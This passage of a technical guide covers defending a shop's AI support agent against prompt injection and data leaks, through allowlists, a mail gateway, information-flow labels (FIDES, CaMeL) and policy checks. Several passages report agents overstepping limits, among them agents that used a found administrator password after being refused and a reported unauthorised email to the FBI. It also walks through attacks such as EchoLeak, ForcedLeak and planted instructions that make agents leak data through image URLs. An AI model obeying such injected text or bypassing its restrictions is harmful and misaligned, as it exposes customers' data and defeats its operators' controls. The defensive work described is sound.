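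An agent vulnerable to prompt injection is an easier deputy to confuse, since the attacker can write to it in English. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, discusses a demonstration by General Analysis in which a developer asks the programming agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor's connector logs in to the database with a role that bypasses all row-level security. A customer can't read other customers' data, but Cursor can, and the text of the customer's ticket may tell it what to fetch.

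Willison notes that this single connector supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta, including a way to get data out. If the agent's database login allows writes, the agent can copy private data to a place the attacker can see, such as the attacker's own ticket. A read-only login would have prevented the agent from getting data out this way.

The usual remedy is to make the deputy act with the requester's authority instead of its own. `refund_order` does this by checking that the order belongs to the current customer, so an email from one customer can't trigger a refund on another's order.

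In the Supabase example, it's less clear who the requester is, because the developer asked for the tickets but the customer wrote the hostile text. A credential tied to the developer would have been just as dangerous, since the developer is entitled to see the whole database. It's safer to give a session no more authority than the least trusted person whose text it will read. For the shop, that means processing each email with the access of the customer who sent it, even when a manager has asked the agent to go through the inbox.

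### When two logins are no better than one

Separate logins for reading and writing add no protection against prompt injection or honest mistakes over a single login with both sets of rights if the model can use either at any time. Suppose an engineer gives the model two tools, `read_query` and `write_query`, each with its own login. A hostile email that reaches the model through `read_query` or the inbox can make the model call `write_query`. Separate logins still help if a thief gets only the reading password, but not if the engineer has put both passwords in the same file.

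A check between the two logins must be able to reject a write, and it must not rely on the model's reason for the write. A broker that approves every well-formed request is another confused deputy. A fixed rule can compare the proposed write with the order's record, and a person can review unusual cases. The benefit of separate logins depends mainly on how good this check is, and there is little evidence to quantify that benefit. Kaya and colleagues compared wide roles with narrow ones, but did not compare one login with two.

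The split also makes writes slower and adds upkeep. Every refund now needs a second connection and the broker, so refunds stop if the broker fails. At 40 writes a day, the shop will hardly notice the extra second. A company whose agent makes thousands of small changes an hour might prefer a writing login that lasts for a whole batch, and accept that a hijacked agent could misuse it for that long.

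The read login remains dangerous however tightly the write login is restricted. The agent uses it to read hostile text from `support_notes` and customers' names and addresses, which are two parts of the trifecta. Even with row policies, if the harness has identified the wrong customer, an agent with permission to send email can disclose a stranger's address without writing to the database.

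## To whom may the agent send email, and what may the message contain?

Even with a read-only login, the model can read customers' names and addresses, and it can send them to anyone if its email tool is unrestricted. The shop can restrict the recipients and contents of the agent's email at the mail gateway, the program that passes the shop's outgoing mail to the internet.

Like the credential broker, the gateway should hold the only credential that can send mail, because an agent that obtains another one can bypass the checks. Nylas, a company that connects software to email accounts, warns that its application-wide keys give access to every connected account, and recommends a narrower key for agents.

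### A domain allowlist

A domain allowlist permits mail to certain domains, the part of an address after the @ sign, and refuses the rest. It suits an agent that writes to a few known organisations. Suppose the shop has a second agent that chases late parcels and writes only to colleagues and one courier. The gateway's check could look like this in Python:

```python
ALLOWED = {"shop.example", "northcourier.example"}

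def approved_recipients(to, cc, bcc):
    approved = []
    for entry in to + cc + bcc:
        address = normalise(entry)      # one plain address, or an error
        domain = address.rsplit("@", 1)[1]
        if domain not in ALLOWED:       # exact match only
            raise Refused(address)      # refuse the whole message
        approved.append(address)
    return approved                     # send to these and no others
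```

The check covers Cc and Bcc because a copy discloses as much as the original. Bcc recipients are easy to miss because they normally appear only in the "envelope", the list of recipients that mail servers deliver to, which is separate from the To and Cc lines that people see. A gateway that receives finished messages therefore has to check the envelope.

The `normalise` function removes the display name, lowercases the domain and converts any accented or non-Latin letters in the domain to the standard ASCII form. It should reject unusual entries, such as those with two addresses or with a comment in parentheses, which the email standard allows inside an address.

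Odd addresses are dangerous because two programs may parse them differently. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes a test on a live support agent in which the mail system and the account lookup did this. The attacker had proved ownership of one mailbox, but the lookup returned somebody else's profile. The gateway avoids this by sending to the cleaned addresses, so no later program has to interpret the original text.

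Here is how the check treats four addresses:

| Recipient | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `claims@northcourier.example` | Sent | The domain is on the list |
| `claims@northc0urier.example` | Refused | A zero replaces the letter "o", so this is a different domain |
| `claims@mail.northcourier.example` | Refused | The list doesn't include this subdomain |
| `northcourier.claims@gmail.com` | Refused | Anyone could have opened this account |

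A looser comparison would be easy to bypass. If the code only checked that the address contained `northcourier.example`, it would accept addresses at `northcourier.example.attacker.example`. If it only checked that the address ended with that string, it would accept addresses at `notnorthcourier.example`.

The subdomain may well belong to the courier, but companies often let outside firms run subdomains for surveys or marketing, so someone should check before adding it. If a supplier does use Gmail, the shop should list the supplier's full address, because listing the domain would permit mail to every Gmail user.

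### Taking the recipient from the customer's record

The support agent can't use a short list of domains, because customers write from anywhere and many of them use the large providers. The shop can instead stop the model from choosing the recipient. Its email tool, `reply_to_customer`, accepts a subject and a body but no address. A reply then works like this:

1. An email arrives. The harness opens a ticket (the shop's record of one case) and attaches the customer's number, say 318.
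2. The harness records the same number for the database session, so the row policies show the model only customer 318's data.
3. The model calls `reply_to_customer` with the text of its answer.
4. The gateway looks up the ticket's customer, reads the email address on record and sends the reply there. It ignores every address in the incoming email, including those in Cc and Reply-To.

This also reduces the harm when the harness identifies the wrong customer. If someone forges an email from customer 318, the agent reads customer 318's records, but the answer goes to the real customer 318, so the forger doesn't see it. A person with no record gets a reply at the address they wrote from, in a session where the agent can't see any customer's data.

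Ignoring the incoming Cc line matters because, on some of the agents that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire tested, an outsider could forge a customer's address, put their own address in Cc, and receive a copy of the confidential reply.

Fixing the recipient doesn't limit what the message contains. A conference report reproduced by mbgsec (2025) describes how Sharbat, a security researcher, emailed instructions to a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent emailed back the contents of a customer database. A gateway that only allows replies to the sender would have let these messages through, because Sharbat was the sender. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the researchers' own newsletter, says the agent leaked the company's entire customer database and that the injection no longer works. Row policies like the shop's would have limited the leak to whatever the database held about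 Sharbat.

### Protecting the address on record

In 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts because Meta's support agent sent password-reset messages to addresses the hackers had supplied. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which a hacker asks the agent to link a new email address to someone else's account. The agent does so and sends a reset code to the new address.

In its breach notice, quoted in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security), Meta blamed a bug in "a separate code path". The system did not check that the address in the request matched the one on the account. According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. SecurityWeek notes that rightful owners may have accessed some of those accounts, so the true number of victims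 may be lower.

Meta also said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". That fits the rest of the notice, because the missing safeguard was a comparison of two addresses in ordinary code. The attackers simply asked, with no need for an elaborate injection. The comparison would have stopped all of them, including any that a more suspicious model might have failed to refuse. Meta disabled the chatbot and removed the code path that let it reset accounts.

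The video and the notice describe slightly different faults, and the shop has to avoid both. The gateway must not send to an address from the conversation, and the agent must not be able to change the address on record. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the agent change customer 318's email address and then request a reply, which the gateway would send to the attacker.

The Jerusalem Post reports that, in a demonstration, researchers at the security company Zenity used fake service requests to make Salesforce's Einstein agent redirect all customer communications to addresses they controlled.

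The shop's `support_agent` role can read the email column but can't change it. The danger will come when someone proposes an `update_contact_details` function to save staff time. Salesforce kept such a function but added a human check. Its *Security Advisories* (2025) record that from 14 August a person had to confirm an agent's changes to customer contact details. Eleven days later the company extended this requirement to other actions, including password resets and order cancellations.

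The shop would be safer if customers logged in to the website and changed their email address themselves. The website should notify the old address, and the gateway should keep using that address for tickets that are already open. Customers who have lost both their password and their old mailbox would need help from staff.

### How data leaves through a permitted address

An email to the right person can still send data to somebody else. A link can carry data in its web address, and the site's owner receives that data when the reader clicks. A remote image doesn't need a click. The message contains only the image's web address, so the reader's mail program requests the image from the server at that address. If the address includes a neighbour's phone number, the server's owner receives the number. Some mail programs block remote images, but the shop can't choose which program its customers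 use.

An attachment can contain data that neither the agent nor a reviewer notices, such as a hidden sheet of other customers' orders in a spreadsheet. A gateway that scans only the message body will miss it. The support agent doesn't need to attach files, so its email tool shouldn't accept them.

An agent with full control of a mailbox could create a rule that forwards copies of its mail elsewhere, and mail would then leave without any further tool call. The agent's credential should therefore exclude access to mailbox settings. Varonis' *Exfil Out&Look for Logs* (2026) describes how Outlook add-ins can also take email data out of an organisation without leaving forensic traces.

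None of the gateway's checks apply to the agent's other tools. If the support agent has a tool for opening web pages, a page request can carry data out just as an image request can.

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak: trusted domains that fetch for others

Companies often respond to these leaks by adding a second allowlist, for the domains that links and images may point to. In EchoLeak, that list failed even though every domain on it belonged there.

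Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how an outsider could email an employee and make Copilot leak data when the employee later asked it about something else. Copilot would find the outsider's email, follow the instructions in it and include an image in its reply. The image's web address would contain private data, so the data would leak when the employee's browser automatically loaded the image.

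Microsoft had three defences against this, and all of them failed:

- A classifier looked for prompt injection, but the email read like instructions to a human colleague.
- A filter removed links to outside sites, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link.
- A list of permitted domains limited where images could come from, but a Microsoft Teams service on one of them would fetch an outside address on request.

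The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the Teams service as a proxy because it passed the request on to the attacker's server. The browser contacted only Microsoft, as the domain list required. Ravia writes that no setting available to a customer's administrator could have prevented the leak. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time, so a current model might refuse the instructions, but the flaw in the domain list did not depend on the model.

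A similar flaw turned up in the same product a year later. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the permitted domain was Bing, whose image search also fetches outside addresses. A victim had to click one link to a genuine Microsoft site. Copilot had a filter that made images in its answers harmless, but it ran only after the answer was complete, and the browser requested the image while the text was still appearing. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. Varonis advises companies to check their lists of permitted domains for any that fetch addresses supplied by users, and to clean a model's output before anything displays it.

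The shop could make the same mistake by permitting a link shortener or a survey site, even a respectable one. A shortener sends visitors wherever whoever created the link chooses, and a survey site may let anyone create a form that collects answers. Listing exact pages on the shop's own website is safer.

### ForcedLeak: a trusted domain with a new owner

ForcedLeak was a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts the account by Noma Labs, the security group that found it. A stranger could put instructions in a web form for sales enquiries, and the agent would read them when an employee asked it to handle the enquiry. The agent could then look up other people's email addresses and send them out in a request for an image.

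Salesforce had a list of domains that images could come from. One of them, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. From then on, the list permitted requests to a server they controlled.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. By then Salesforce had recovered the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), had begun to block agents from sending output to any web address not on a "Trusted URL" list. The company called this "a crucial defense-in-depth control". The new list helps because it covers the agent's output directly, but it could fail in the same way if a listed domain expires.

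When the shop adds an email domain to an allowlist, it is trusting the domain's current owner, but the entry still applies if the domain changes hands. If the courier closes and its domain lapses, whoever buys it can receive everything the parcel agent sends to `claims@northcourier.example`. The shop should make a named person responsible for each entry, set a review date, and remove entries that nobody uses. It should also set its own domains to renew automatically. Checking each domain's registration monthly would catch some changes of ownership, though public registration records often hide the owner.

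### Controls on the message itself

The shop can also restrict what the agent writes in its emails. The main options differ in how much they prevent and how much they reduce the agent's usefulness.

| Control | What it prevents | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Any wording the shop didn't write | Wrong values, or the wrong template | Can't answer unusual questions |
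| Plain text, with unlisted links removed | Remote images, hidden text, disguised links | Private data written out in words | Plainer email, some useful links lost |
| Scanning for personal data | Phone numbers, card numbers and similar patterns | Details with no fixed pattern | False alarms that staff must check |
| Drafts that a person sends | Anything the reader recognises as wrong | Anything the reader misses | Staff time |

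With fixed templates, the model chooses one, such as "refund issued", and ordinary code fills in the order number and amount from the database. An attacker who controls the model can then choose only among templates the shop has written.

A template loses most of this protection if one of its fields accepts free text. Many support chatbots will email a transcript of the conversation. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire point out that an attacker can use this to send phishing emails, because the transcript includes whatever the attacker typed.

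Plain text removes remote images and invisible writing, but most mail programs turn a written web address into a clickable link, so the gateway also has to remove unlisted web addresses. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes a newer product that does this by default, showing no web addresses in the agent's output until an administrator lists them as trusted. The shop would need to list its own returns page to keep the agent's most useful link.

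Plain text is also safer for incoming mail. An email can contain a formatted version and a plain version with completely different words. In one of Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's examples, the employee sees a harmless request in the formatted version while the agent processes an injected instruction in the plain one. Nylas recommends removing HTML and hidden content before passing a message to the model. The shop should also show staff exactly the text the model received.

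### How well can a scanner find personal data?

A simple scanner matches patterns, such as eleven digits that could be a phone number, so it can't distinguish a neighbour's number from the courier's. The gateway also has the recipient's identity, so it can permit contact details from that customer's own record, plus a short list of public numbers for the shop and its couriers. It can hold any others, such as the neighbour's, for a person to review.

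This still misses information that has no pattern. "The lady at number 12 is in hospital until Friday" contains no phone number or email address. An injected instruction could also tell the model to spell out a number in words. A language model could check for such cases, but an attacker might fool it too. Christodorescu and colleagues make this point about any probabilistic check. If it is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. A stricter approach tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks the agent from sending it to anyone not entitled to that source.

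Good measurements of these controls on agents' outgoing email are scarce. The accounts of EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ForcedLeak show that particular filters failed, but they don't give an error rate. The arithmetic for the shop is still useful. Suppose one in 1,000 of its emails contains another person's data, and a scanner catches 95% of those but wrongly holds 2% of the harmless ones. The shop sends about 6,000 emails in 30 days:

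- about six contain another person's data, and the scanner misses one of these roughly every three months;
- it also holds about 120 harmless emails, so only about one in 22 held messages is a real leak.

The shop can test its scanner by planting other customers' details in copies of old replies. If the scanner catches all of 300 planted leaks, its true miss rate is probably below 1%, since a scanner that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. This estimate applies to leaks like the planted ones and is little guide to how often the scanner would miss data that an attacker is trying to disguise.

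### Drafts that a person sends

The strongest form of draft control is a credential that can create drafts but can't send them. Nylas suggests this for agents that prepare replies for review. It also offers a two-step send, in which the agent requests confirmation with one tool call and sends the message with another. The harness has to require a person's approval between the two calls, or the model may be able to make both.

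Draft-only access suits a personal assistant, which may need to write to anyone and so can't rely on a short allowlist. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (September 2026) reported a user's claim that ChatGPT had sent an email to the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. If the claim is true, draft-only access would have kept the email in the user's drafts folder.

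Reviewing all 200 of the shop's daily emails at a minute each would take more than three hours. A reasonable compromise is to send routine updates from templates without review, send other replies as plain text if the scanner finds nothing, and keep the rest as drafts. Replies about complaints or legal threats should also stay as drafts, because a badly worded sentence in one can be expensive.

### False or abusive messages to the right customer

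An allowlist checks only the recipient, so it can't stop a false message to a permitted one. For example, the agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when `refund_order` returned an error. A template can help here because the gateway can refuse to send "refund issued" unless the refunds table has a matching row, but the gateway can't check a free-text promise, such as one to replace a broken vase by Tuesday.

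An attacker can also exploit customers' trust in the shop. In one test, Ayoub and De Ceukelaire forged a customer's address and got the company's chatbot to send that customer a phishing email from the company's own support address. Taking the recipient from the customer's record wouldn't have helped, since the customer was the intended victim. The usual checks for forged senders wouldn't have flagged the email, because it came from the company. Removing unlisted links would make such an email much less useful to the attacker, and holding emails that contain unknown phone numbers would block the version that asks the customer to call a fake helpline.

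Other harmful messages contain nothing a filter could detect. An email that wrongly accuses a customer of fraud may go to the right recipient and contain no links or anyone else's data. A cap on sending would limit how many customers received one, but only a fixed template or an attentive person reading the draft would be likely to stop the first.

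## Which actions should fixed rules block before they reach a tool?

A policy check can consider both what the agent has read and where it is sending data, because every tool call passes through it. The mail gateway can check who will receive a message but has no record of what the agent read before writing it, while the database can restrict what the agent reads but can't control where the data goes next.

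The check is ordinary code between the model and its tools. When the model proposes a call, the code compares the tool, the arguments and the earlier calls in the session with written rules, then allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person. The model must not be able to change the code or the rules. It must also not be able to bypass the check, so the credential broker and the mail gateway should accept only calls that the check has passed.

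*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules on a separate server, which the agent's program checks with before each call. Connecting an agent takes about ten lines of code, and one set of rules can cover several agents. The paper gives no measurements of how well the system works.

### Three rules for the support agent

Suppose the support agent has four tools: one to read records, one to request a refund, one to reply to the customer and one to pass the case to a colleague. Three rules might look like this:

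```
TOOLS_FOR = {
    "delivery question": [read_records, reply_to_customer, ask_staff],
    "refund request":    [read_records, refund_order,
                          reply_to_customer, ask_staff]
}

function check(call, ticket, history):

    # Rule 1: only the tools this kind of task needs
    if call.tool is not in TOOLS_FOR[ticket.kind]:
        return REFUSE

    # Rule 2: refund only an order that the customer named
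    if call.tool is refund_order:
        if call.order_id is not in numbers_in(ticket.email):
            return HOLD

    # Rule 3: no outside email after reading another customer's data
    if call.tool is reply_to_customer:
        for each row in history.rows_read:
            if row.customer_id is not ticket.customer_id:
                return REFUSE

    return ALLOW
```

Under the first rule, a malicious instruction in a delivery question can't trigger a refund. The ticket type can come from a menu on the shop's contact form, or from a model that can only choose from the list of types. An attacker can get a message classified as a refund request, but that only makes available the same tools as any other customer's refund request.

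The second rule holds calls that the database would allow, such as a refund of order 5172 when the customer named order 5127. It also holds a refund when the customer writes "the blue vase" instead of an order number, so a person has to review that refund.

The third rule backs up the row policies. If an engineer's change for a sales dashboard exposes everyone's orders to the agent, the check blocks the reply once the agent has read another customer's row. The agent can still pass the case to a colleague. The check needs a customer number to tell whose row the agent has read, but sales totals and some queries leave it out. The reading tool should add the number automatically, and the check should treat any row without one as another customer's.

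Rules like these also catch an agent's own mistakes. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated airline and retail customer service, with no attacker. One airline rule requires the agent to confirm that none of a booking's flights has been flown before cancelling it. Another requires the refund amount to come from a booking record that the agent has looked up. With the policy only in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least one rule in 9 of 50 airline tasks. With SOTERIA, which checks a plan in advance and then every call, it broke none, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 64% to 88%. The researchers counted violations with the same rules that SOTERIA enforces, so the rise in completed tasks is better evidence that it helps than the absence of violations.

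### Labels that travel with the data

The third rule is both too strict and too loose. Once the agent has read a single row that doesn't belong to the customer, it can't even tell the customer that a parcel is on its way. Yet the rule lets through a neighbour's phone number from the customer's own support note, because that row belongs to the customer. The rule tracks which rows the agent has read, but not whether information from them ends up in the email.

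Information-flow control follows the data. Each value carries a source label, which shows whether an outsider could have written it, and a secrecy label, which lists who may read it. When a program combines two values *x* and *y*, only people on both lists may read the result:

readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

At the shop, the customer and staff may both read an order record, but only staff may read support notes. The check therefore allows a reply based only on the order record to go to the customer, but blocks one that also uses the support note containing the neighbour's number. With source labels, a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted.

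*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system with two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted, and it may send data only to people on the data's list of readers. The second rule alone wouldn't stop a hostile email from triggering a refund, since a refund reveals no secret.

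Applied literally, the first rule would stop the shop's agent from working. It is hard to tell which words in a prompt influenced a model's output, so everything the model writes after reading a customer's email has to count as untrusted, including every refund request. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and can answer only "yes" or "no" to a narrow question, such as whether the customer wants a refund. The policy can accept that answer because it can't contain an instruction. An attacker can force a "yes", but could get the same result by asking for a refund.

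Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in email and calendars, Slack, banking and travel, with hostile instructions planted in the tools' output. Using GPT-4o, they counted 152 planted instructions that worked against an unprotected agent and none that worked against FIDES with its rules on. However, FIDES completed only 41–59% of the harmless tasks, depending on the setting, while the unprotected agent completed 70–99%. Newer models than GPT-4o handle such restrictions better.

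The test also gave the defence an advantage, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if some attack in the benchmark used it. A shop has no list of the fields attackers will use, and if it wrongly labels support_notes as trusted, the rules will let hostile text through. Labels also can't stop an outsider from inferring information from the agent's behaviour, such as whether it sent an email.

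### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, makes the agent plan before it reads anything untrusted. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and it writes a short program. A quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text when the program calls for it. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the rules at each tool call. A refund program might look like this:

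```
order = read_order(ticket.order_id)
asks  = quarantined_model("Does this email ask for a refund?",
                          ticket.email, answer: yes or no)
if asks and order has no delivery scan:
    refund_order(order.id)
    reply_to_customer(template "refund issued")
```

A hostile email can change the answer to the question, and therefore whether the last two lines run, but it can't add a line. Similarly, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model of agents, changing data labelled untrusted can't change any value that tests as trusted.

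The incoming email can still affect what a message contains. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to its user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can't change who receives the email, but it can change the text. The refund program's fixed template prevents this for routine replies.

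CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy. That suits an employee's assistant, but the shop's requests come from strangers. If the privileged model took a customer's email as its instructions, the customer could dictate the program. The shop therefore has to base the program on its own standing instructions and treat the whole email as data. The shop handles only a few kinds of ticket, so its developers could write one program for each and do without the privileged model. This is close to a pattern Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate with a customer-service chatbot, where the model only picks from a fixed list of actions.

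Some rules, such as "every refund must be followed by a message to the customer", concern what happens after a call, so they can't be checked at the time of the call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks CaMeL's program before any of it runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns the path to the model, which tries to repair the program. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo rules this way. Most of the others depend on facts that emerge only during the run, such as who can open a shared file.

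With the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks and CaMeLoT completed 51. Both systems blocked 17 of the tasks, and in another 22 both allowed a program that didn't complete the task.

Labels can also get lost when one agent instructs another. Suppose the support agent asks the parcel agent to chase a delivery and pastes in the customer's words. The parcel agent treats the whole message, including any hostile text, as a request from its user. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack, but a hostile entry in the database made the last agent also email the summary to an outsider. Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

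Peters-Gill and colleagues then ran AgentDojo's attacks on teams of agents built on five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channels. Older models account for most of the 12.9%. Without any defence, 36.1% of attacks worked on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 on GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result does not show immunity, because adaptive attackers in a large test had some success against every frontier model they tried.

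CaMeL seems to hurt performance less as models improve. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the two strongest models. The separate channels reduced those two models' completion rates by less than one further point. All these tests ran without rules about who may read what, so they measure only the benefits and drawbacks of keeping untrusted text away from the planning.

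### Data-flow rules inside the database

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes moving such rules into the database, where they would cover every agent that connects. Its prototype, FlowGuard, adds each rule's test to the query, so the database checks the rule while it computes the answer. That would help with the shop's third rule, because the database can count the customers behind a total even though the total has no customer number attached.

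One of FlowGuard's example rules allows a user's status to change only from "Created" to "Verified", and otherwise leaves the row unchanged. The shop could use the same method to stop an agent from marking an undispatched order as delivered. FlowGuard can't yet handle statuses that return to an earlier value, so it wouldn't suit orders that staff sometimes reopen.

Another rule keeps any row not marked as sanitised out of the model's prompt. It would keep customer text pasted into support_notes away from the agent, but only until those notes are marked as sanitised, and no known filter can guarantee that free text contains no injection.

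In early tests with a single rule, FlowGuard added almost no time to most of the standard analytical queries. Summers and colleagues haven't yet extended it to an agent's other tools, so the shop would still need a check on email.

### What strict rules cost

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured what each kind of rule contributes. Before the agent reads anything, a model writes a plan from the user's request and the list of available tools. The plan lists the tools the task should need, limits any arguments that the request specifies (such as a named recipient), and sets which steps must come first. Plain code then compares every call with the plan, which takes about six microseconds.

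Shavit replayed AgentDojo logs from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and reported results for 76 tasks held out from the design work. The full set of rules cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but also flagged at least one call in 40% of the harmless tasks.

Many of the false alarms came from the agent looking things up in the user's own mail, files or messages. Shavit therefore tried exempting these local reads, since an injected read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. To compare the versions fairly, the table counts an attack as stopped if the rules catch its first harmful step, even if they let a harmless lookup through first. On that measure, the full set lets through 2.0% of attacks.

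| Rules | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks flagged at all | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool list | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool list and argument limits | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tool list, argument limits and order of steps | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tool list and argument limits, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The 8.8% in the last row covers only blocks, and a call with a wrong argument gets a flag instead. The 4.3% assumes that flagged calls don't run either. If the shop let them run, only the tool list would protect it, and about 9.6% of attacks would succeed. Getting to 4.3% therefore means that a quarter of harmless tasks have at least one call that fails or waits for review.

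The order rules gave the least protection relative to how much work they disrupted. Exempting local reads did not weaken security at the harmful step, but also exempting web-page fetches raised the attack success rate under the full rules from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a fetch can send data out in the web address.

Restricting which tools the agent can use provides most of the protection. In AgentDojo's version, a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. This let through 6.5% of attacks and didn't reduce the number of harmless tasks completed. The shop should therefore write this rule before it spends time on anything more elaborate.

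A replay can't show whether an agent would find another route after a refusal, so it may make the rules look safer than they are. It also counts every blocked task as a failure, although a live agent might adapt and finish the job. A live trial would settle both points. Shavit ran a small one with GPT-5.2, but the model ignored the injected instruction in all 20 attacked runs, so the rules had no injected actions to block.

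Twenty runs without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, and the trial reused the attack from the old logs. Still, the fall from 45.7% to 3.3% came from an agent that often obeys injections, so a current model should gain much less from the rules against the same attack. The rules remain worth having against attackers who adapt, and against mistakes like those in the airline tests.

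### Who writes the rules

People can write the rules once for a business with a settled procedure. He et al. had a model draft rules from each policy document, then corrected the draft by checking it against the document clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 rules. They still found wrong and missing rules when they later audited their results. The shop should expect similar errors and test its rules on old tickets before using them.

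Nobody can list in advance every request a general-purpose assistant will get, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write rules for each task from the user's request. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Bans take priority, and code refuses any call that no rule allows. A company can add permanent rules that come first, so a task's rules can't lift a company ban. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful as before.

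*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies and doesn't cover attacks on the agent's text output. Progent wouldn't block a false promise in a permitted reply, or an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as a convincing lie about a broken vase.

### When a legitimate task needs an unlisted tool

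In Shavit's logs, at least 15% of the harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. At the shop, a customer might ask for a refund on one order and a new delivery address for another. The simplest response is to refuse the address change and have the agent pass it to a colleague.

The wording of a refusal can affect what the agent does next. Some of the agents that Kaya and colleagues tested reacted to a rejected request by logging in with an administrator's password they had found. Progent's refusal gives the reason and repeats the user's original task. SOTERIA also shows the agent the remaining steps of its plan, so it has an approved way to continue.

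Progent can also widen the rules during a task. If a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, nobody knows which tools it needs until it opens the email. An attacker's instructions can arrive the same way, and *Extending the Formalism* warns that they might loosen the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to check whether the proposed rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. If so, somebody has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect at once.

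Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The 1.0% attack success rate came from a run in which the system automatically approved every widening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and each widening, no attack succeeded.

The shop doesn't need to widen the agent's list of allowed actions in the middle of a task. It can send unlisted actions to staff, count them each month, and have a developer add a tool when the same request keeps coming up.

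### A second model as judge

A company can also use a second model to check whether each call looks acceptable. This model can take meaning into account, so it might flag a neighbour's phone number that no pattern would catch, and nobody has to write a formal rule.

Having a model judge each action produced weak results in customer-service tests by He and colleagues, who used the NeMo Guardrails toolkit. In the airline tasks, it reduced policy violations from 29 to 23 with GPT-5.4-mini and made no difference with Claude Opus 4.6, which had 11 either way. In the retail tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's violations rose from 25 to 28. The judge and the agent were the same model in each case, so they probably misread the policy in the same places. A stronger judge might do better.

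A fixed rule gives the same result for the same call, however persuasive the surrounding text is, and engineers can test it in advance. Fixed rules miss cases that nobody anticipated until someone adds a rule for them. An LLM judge may catch such cases, but its decision can change with the wording, and an attacker can write text to manipulate the judge as well as the agent.

A judge that can only add refusals may delay the shop's work by mistake, but one that can release calls the rules have stopped may let an attack through. Shavit's judge can release calls. To protect it from injection, Shavit shows it the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but never what the tools returned. With local reads exempt, the judge released about a quarter of the wrongly flagged calls and none of the more than 220 harmful ones. However, the call arguments it reads can contain an attacker's words, and Shavit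 didn't test an attack aimed at the judge.

The shop could use a judge that checks free-text replies for other people's details and can hold a message. The judge shouldn't be able to release a refund or an email that a fixed rule has stopped.

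## When should a person approve an action, and does approval work?

Some calls matter too much for the agent to make alone and need judgement that a fixed rule can't supply. The policy check can hold such a call at a confirmation gate until an authorised person approves it. This takes staff time and makes the customer wait. It protects the shop only if the approver notices when something is wrong, and people in recent experiments often failed to notice.

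### Choosing what needs approval

A workable rule considers whether staff can reverse the action, how many records it changes and whether its effect leaves the organisation:

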